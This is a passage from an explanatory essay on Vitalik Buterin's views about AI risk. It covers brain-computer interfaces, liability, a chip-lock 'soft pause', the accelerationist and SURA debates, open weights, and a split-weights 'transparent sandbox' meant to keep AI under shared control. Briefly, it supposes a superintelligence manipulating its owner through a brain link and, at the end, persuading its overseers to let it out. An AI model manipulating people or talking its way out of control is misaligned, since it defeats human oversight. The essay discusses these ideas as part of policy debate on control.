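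They measured what people do through ordinary bodies, and Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, acknowledges that people might think faster than they act. Jiang still expects diminishing returns, because a person has to confirm what the device decodes. The brain may prepare several words before settling on one, or start to plan a movement and then cancel it. A device that waits for confirmation can go only as fast as the person decides. If it doesn't wait, it may undermine human agency by acting on something the person never chose.

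People could make decisions slowly and still keep control. Ten bits are enough to choose among 1,024 options, and heads of government run countries while making far fewer than one decision a second. But the machine would produce the options, and a person who can't tell a good one from a bad one isn't really in charge. A faster connection does little to fix this, so Buterin's path depends mainly on making people smarter, which nobody knows how to do.

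BCIs can still do a lot for agency in a person's own life. Matt Angle works at Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a stake in the question. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he accepts that human decisions are slow but points out that paralyzed people may want to feel themselves move rather than tell a robot what to do. This is a good reason to build better implants, but it has little to do with steering a superintelligence.

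### Would the human part survive?

Buterin rejected the Star Trek future because competition would favor machines that don't wait for human orders. The same pressure would apply to a human-AI hybrid. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, compared such a hybrid to a plane built around a bird. If the goal is to get from New York to London as fast as possible, the bird only adds weight. Wiblin thought that keeping humans in the system would require a ban on pure AI, and that brain-computer interfaces would probably arrive too late.

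Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify, whereas success in the human world often depends on politics, including deceiving others and seeing through deception. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that such contests drove the evolution of human intelligence, so people may be unusually good at them. Buterin also pointed out that developers train AI on huge amounts of human writing and video, so in a sense they are already building AI around the human mind.

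That last point supports Wiblin at least as much. Just as engineers can learn from birds without putting one in the plane, an AI can learn from human writing without having a human attached to it. The point about politics is stronger while the other players are human, but machines can learn politics too. Buterin conceded that competition might win in the long run. He mentioned Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which imagines an economy of uploaded minds that copy themselves until there is no room for leisure. He worried that the minds able to pay for their own computing might then be less and less conscious. He said his first instinct in such a world might be to leave on a spacecraft at 99% of the speed of light.

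So the merger has the same problem that led Buterin to rule out human command, because it would need an agreement to keep pure AI from outcompeting it. If people could enforce such an agreement, they might also be able to keep ordinary humans in command or avoid building superintelligence at all, and Buterin's process of elimination would no longer leave only one option.

Suppose the hybrid does survive. Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, argues that such devices raise basic questions about what a conscious self is. The machine's share of the computing, even if it is nearly all of it, may not matter much for control, since most of what an ordinary brain does is unconscious and people still regard the resulting decisions as their own. Control depends more on whether the rest of the system would follow if the person changed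 their mind. A hybrid could pass this test for a long time, but it would fail if the machine could also change what the person wanted.

### Privacy, manipulation and unequal access

Buterin's story of the child and the slave makes manipulation especially worrying, because a two-way brain link might let a superintelligence persuade its owner much more effectively than conversation would.

Present technology is nowhere near linking minds to a superintelligence. *Aren't you worried about mind control?* (Kozai, 2026) compares brain stimulation to putting a charge on the wires to every office in a building when the aim was to send one office a message. People feel buzzing or tapping, or see spots of light that don't form a picture. This is reassuring about mind control, but it is a problem for Buterin's path, because until devices can send the brain more meaningful signals, information from the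 machine still has to reach people through their eyes and ears.

Reading the brain is further along, so privacy is the more immediate problem. Jiang expects better recordings to pick up emotions and words that a person imagines but doesn't mean to say. The man in the study by Card and colleagues could turn on a privacy mode that stopped the system from saving his data, but only because the researchers chose to provide one. Hackers are another danger. *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes the software on these devices as largely unguarded. Open-source code would let outsiders check that a privacy mode works and look for flaws, but it wouldn't stop an employer or a government from demanding the recordings.

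Access may be harder to solve. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *8 recommendations to shape the future of our brain commons* (2026) warns that medical breakthroughs could stay out of reach for most of the world, and that BCI companies are already locking customers into their products. Zheng and Meister describe a severe case of such dependence, in which the main companies behind one kind of retinal implant went out of business and left patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Open designs would at least let others repair the implants.

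Buterin answers that access to ChatGPT already divides people into "enhanced" and "unenhanced," and that all these problems would be worse with superintelligent AIs that act independently of humans. But brain surgery costs much more than a chatbot, even if the implant designs are free. If only people with implants could keep up with superintelligence, the first to afford them might become the kind of small elite he doesn't want steering the future.

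## Should AI be slowed down, and who could be trusted to do it?

Air filters, secure software and brain implants all take years to build and spread, and many people in AI safety doubt that humanity has that long. In *d/acc*, Buterin calls this the most compelling argument against his 2023 essay. He writes that AI that can do whatever people can might be three years away, and superintelligence another three. In that case, someone has to slow the dangerous technologies as well as speed up the good ones, and slowing them takes strong regulation that may upset powerful people.

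Buterin admits that in 2023 he offered nothing more specific than "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence. So in January 2025 he asked what regulation he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence possibly five years away. He proposed legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a way to temporarily shut down most of the world's AI chips.

Buterin was wary of regulation for two reasons. First, lawmakers tend to write rules for the technology of the day. The California bill SB-1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model comparable to the best for about $6 million. Second, governments usually exempt their own armed forces, and Buterin thinks a military is the most likely to be responsible if superintelligence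 ends in disaster.

### Liability

Buterin would start by making users liable for the harm their AI causes, because they decide what it does. Users who might have to pay for an AI's mistakes have a reason to choose one that keeps checking what they want, which is the kind Buterin wants companies to build. User liability also gives companies less reason to keep their models secret or spy on their customers.

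The usual objection to holding users liable is that many are poor or anonymous, so nobody could collect from them. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company is big enough to sue, and will demand products that won't get it sued. But he accepts that someone with money must have a reason to be careful, so he would extend liability to deployers, who offer AI as a service, and to developers. He would place more liability on companies that keep control of their models than on those that give it up.

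Buterin's most unusual idea is to make the owners of hacked equipment liable too. If an AI broke into a laboratory's machines and used them to make a virus, the laboratory would owe damages. This would give nearly everyone a reason to install the defenses that d/acc calls for, though it seems harsh on a small clinic targeted by an extremely capable attacker.

Liability works less well the larger the disaster, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of doing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company's expected loss is only 1% of its value, or $5 billion, so it has a hundredth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster. Liability also fails if everyone dies, because nobody is left to sue. Buterin acknowledges that it doesn't apply to militaries either.

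### The soft pause

Buterin's stronger proposal, the soft pause, is a standing ability to cut the world's available AI computing power by about 90–99% for one or two years. He thinks a year of "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. A hundred is probably too many, but scientists produced Covid vaccines in under a year, and a new vaccine normally takes many years.

One way to slow AI down is to put a secure component in every new industrial AI chip. The chip would keep running only if it received signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same three signatures would unlock all of these chips, so the bodies could not stop one country's data centers while letting another's continue. Laptops and phones would be exempt.

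All three bodies have to sign, so any one of them can start a pause by refusing. Suppose each has a 50% chance of recognizing a real emergency, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is:

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

But this also makes a needless shutdown more likely. If each of the three bodies independently has a 5% chance of refusing for a bad reason in a given year, the chance of a needless shutdown that year is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

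This scheme creates some of the central power that Buterin fears. A body could threaten to withhold its signature until it got something it wanted, and Buterin already distrusts one such body, the World Health Organization. He defends the scheme by saying it treats everyone equally. The three bodies could stop everyone's AI, but they could not exempt a powerful AI of their own, which a would-be dictator would need. He contrasts this with the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits.

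The equal treatment depends on every chip having the lock. A government that controls a chip factory could secretly make some without it, which would bring back the military exemption that Buterin wants to rule out. He proposes random inspections, but armies are reluctant to let foreigners into their data centers. The lock would also do little until new chips had replaced most of the old ones, which is a problem for a plan meant for short timelines. And a pause would take computing power away from people who use AI to design vaccines or find software bugs.

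In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a much shorter delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

Even a two-year pause would only delay AI development. Buterin says a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now. Developers would also learn to do more with their remaining chips. If the computing power needed for a given result fell tenfold each year, a 90% cut would set them back by one year and a 99% cut by two. He therefore calls both of his proposals stopgaps, and wants people to use the time to build defenses.

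### The case for going faster

Accelerationists object to slowing AI at all. According to Fortune (2023), Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum computing engineer who posts as "Beff Jezos," and others in the e/acc movement he helps lead hold that the only ethical course is to push technology forward almost regardless of the consequences. Andreessen argues in his manifesto that any slowdown of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is a form of murder.

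Buterin agrees with much of this where medicine is concerned. In *My techno-optimism* he complains that American regulators are far too slow to approve drugs, and that delays to Covid tests and malaria vaccines killed people. He parts from e/acc over AI because a mistake there could kill everyone. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8.2 billion. Even if AI could prevent every one of those deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than:

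60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7 percentage points

If the risk is 5–10%, as researchers guessed in the survey Buterin cites, a delay would have to remove roughly a tenth of it to save as many lives as would be lost by waiting. So the argument about lives favors acceleration only if the risk is very small or a delay would barely reduce it. Many accelerationists believe one or the other.

They also argue that regulation protects the companies that are already ahead. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* applies this argument to AI models that anyone can download. It accepts that Chinese models may raise real security concerns, but says that creating legal uncertainty just to discourage their use would be "incumbent protectionism." Buterin shares the worry, which is one reason he would rather hold users liable than license developers. But he didn't think it applied to SB-1047, because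 the bill's cost threshold exempted all but the most powerful models.

Verdon and Buterin debated in 2026 on a16z crypto's podcast *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. Buterin fears concentrated power, and according to a summary by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Verdon answered that broad acceleration is the best remedy for monopoly. This is plausible if new technology spreads quickly, since newcomers often overtake incumbents. But if the leading AI improves faster the better it gets, as in the worrying case Buterin described to 80,000 Hours, speeding everything up lets it widen its lead sooner.

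The deepest disagreement is over whether anyone should try to steer technology. Andreessen, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, thinks no planner could know enough to do so, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. Verdon has defended billionaires as "kind of proof-of-stake voting," a reference to the system in which people who put up more of a cryptocurrency get more say in running its network. Ethereum works this way, but Buterin doesn't want to run humanity like that, because most people have almost no stake.

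Buterin cites the Montreal Protocol and solar power against the view that markets steer technology best. The protocol is the stronger example, because no single company gained much by protecting the ozone layer. Solar power supports both sides, because governments paid for early panels when they made little commercial sense, and competing manufacturers then drove the price down.

Buterin is also uneasy about e/acc supporters' enthusiasm for military technology. In 2023 he acknowledged that American weapons were doing good in Ukraine. But he argued that being enthusiastic about such weapons in general requires believing that the strongest military power will reliably be on the right side, now and in the future. He asked whether supporting e/acc required betting everything on America.

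Both camps had praised Buterin's 2023 essay, and he recalls the responses as largely positive. The essay was easier to praise because he had not yet said whom he would restrain or how.

### Should worried employees quit?

By late 2026 the debate had come to focus on people who build AI while believing it could kill everyone. Some critics wanted them to quit and say why. In a post arguing against this position, Scott Alexander named it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness." His version, quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz 2026), also calls for safety-minded companies and even whole countries to stop, whether or not their rivals do.

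Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. He doubts it will happen, so he wants to protect a fallback, Plan C, in which safety-minded companies would build the largest lead they could over less careful ones. Shortly before AI became dangerous, they would pause together, use their lead to make one AI safe, and release it just before the others caught up. If the most worried people all resigned, nobody would be left to carry this out.

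Some made-up numbers show what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a worldwide pause has a 20% chance of happening, humanity survives 90% of the time with it, and 50% of the time under Plan C. The overall chance of survival is:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58%

Suppose a wave of resignations raises the chance of a pause to 25% but lowers survival under Plan C to 40%. The total chance of survival falls to 52.5%, and Alexander is right. If the resignations lower survival under Plan C by only two points instead of ten, the total rises slightly, to 58.5%.

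Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a worldwide pause is unlikely and that much of humanity's hope lies in Plan C. But he thinks reasonable forms of SURA would probably help even Plan C, though he is unsure. He also thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue. The economics blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander. He argues that safety takes money and time that only companies with a lead can spare, so if the leaders stopped, the companies behind them would catch up and take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says this did not affect his views.

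### "We are the good guys"

*Contra Scott on SURA* has an unusually personal tone because Alexander has been one of Buterin's heroes since Buterin was a teenager. Buterin claims only "medium confidence" in the piece. He compares Plan C with a jingoistic post by an American tech entrepreneur and concludes that the two plans differ in tone but are functionally almost the same. Both are based on the idea that AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first.

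Buterin argues from Alexander's own earlier writing. In a post from the 2010s, Alexander distinguished weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence, from honest debate, which favors whoever is right. Buterin takes from such posts a rule much like Kant's, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C fails this test because one company following it may gain time for safety, but if five do, each sees the other four as the danger. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he expects an arms race in that case.

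Plan C might also provide very little time. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) critiques what its pseudonymous author takes to be a similar plan at Anthropic, and estimates that the company will have less than a month of lead to use. Buterin's soft pause, by comparison, is meant to last one or two years.

Alexander replied that he also wants bargains that benefit everyone. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of his reply. Alexander accepts that the safety-minded companies might fail to agree on a pause, but he denies that the better side should then surrender. Similarly, he hates war but would not ask Ukrainians to desert. He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think one should do so while its enemies keep theirs.

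This is Alexander's best reply, because it exposes a gap in Buterin's test. SURA works very well if everyone follows it, but it doesn't settle what to do when some people won't. The analogies are weaker, because a company that builds superintelligence creates the danger itself, however good its intentions. A Ukrainian soldier doesn't risk destroying Ukraine by fighting well, and a nuclear weapon can deter an enemy while it sits in a silo. Pace compares such a company to a militia that plans to overthrow Mexico's government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterwards. A government that had stopped the cartels would arrest the militia too.

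*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a middle course in which one company stops training stronger models and moves its staff to safety research and products. If no other company follows, it starts training again. This passes Buterin's test and answers much of Alexander's worry, since the company gives up some of its lead but stays in the field. It does less for employees whose company refuses to try it. Buterin suggests gentler options for them, including work devoted entirely to social benefit or leaving the field with dignity, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026).

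### Open weights and the transparent sandbox

Because Buterin distrusts a small winning group, he also sympathizes with companies, many of them Chinese, that publish open weights, the trained parameters of a model that anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter. He compares AI to the industrial revolution, when much of the world faced industrialized opponents without industry of its own. American companies' plans to share the wealth from AI don't reassure him, because people in other countries would have no enforceable claim to it. He also has trouble taking seriously the charge that open-weight companies are "distillation attackers," which copy stronger models by training on their answers.

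In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that only open weights can make an AI truly the user's property, and that this might decide whether people become "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs." But he adds that criminals can use the same models and that nobody can control access to them.

The safety objection is that nobody can recall published weights. A company can withdraw a model from its servers when it discovers a danger, but it can't delete the copies that others have downloaded, and they can train away the safeguards. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether governments could implement a ban. Buterin's own estimate about laptops strengthens the objection. A soft pause could stop people from running a huge open model in data centers, but after about five years they might run its equivalent at home. Defenses would have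 to be in place by then, and the cyberattacks of late 2026 suggest that many organizations would not have them ready.

For people who find open weights too dangerous, Buterin suggests a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights across several jurisdictions. In a simple version, computers in one country might hold the first half of the network and those in another the second half. Every question would have to pass through both, so neither government could run the model alone or secretly keep a complete copy.

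Buterin ends the essay by asking how he would pursue AI safety if he believed more strongly in imminent superintelligence and in the danger of open weights, while keeping the ethics he learned from Alexander. The sandbox seems to be his answer, so it is probably not his first choice. It would spare people who accept most of Alexander's fears from having to trust one company.

A model whose weights were split among countries would run more slowly than one kept in one place, and the split would work only if nobody had kept a full copy. Whoever trains a model normally has all its weights, so the countries would need to share control from the start of training. They would still have to agree on what to ask the AI and whether to believe its answers, and a superintelligence as persuasive as Buterin fears might talk all of them into letting it out.
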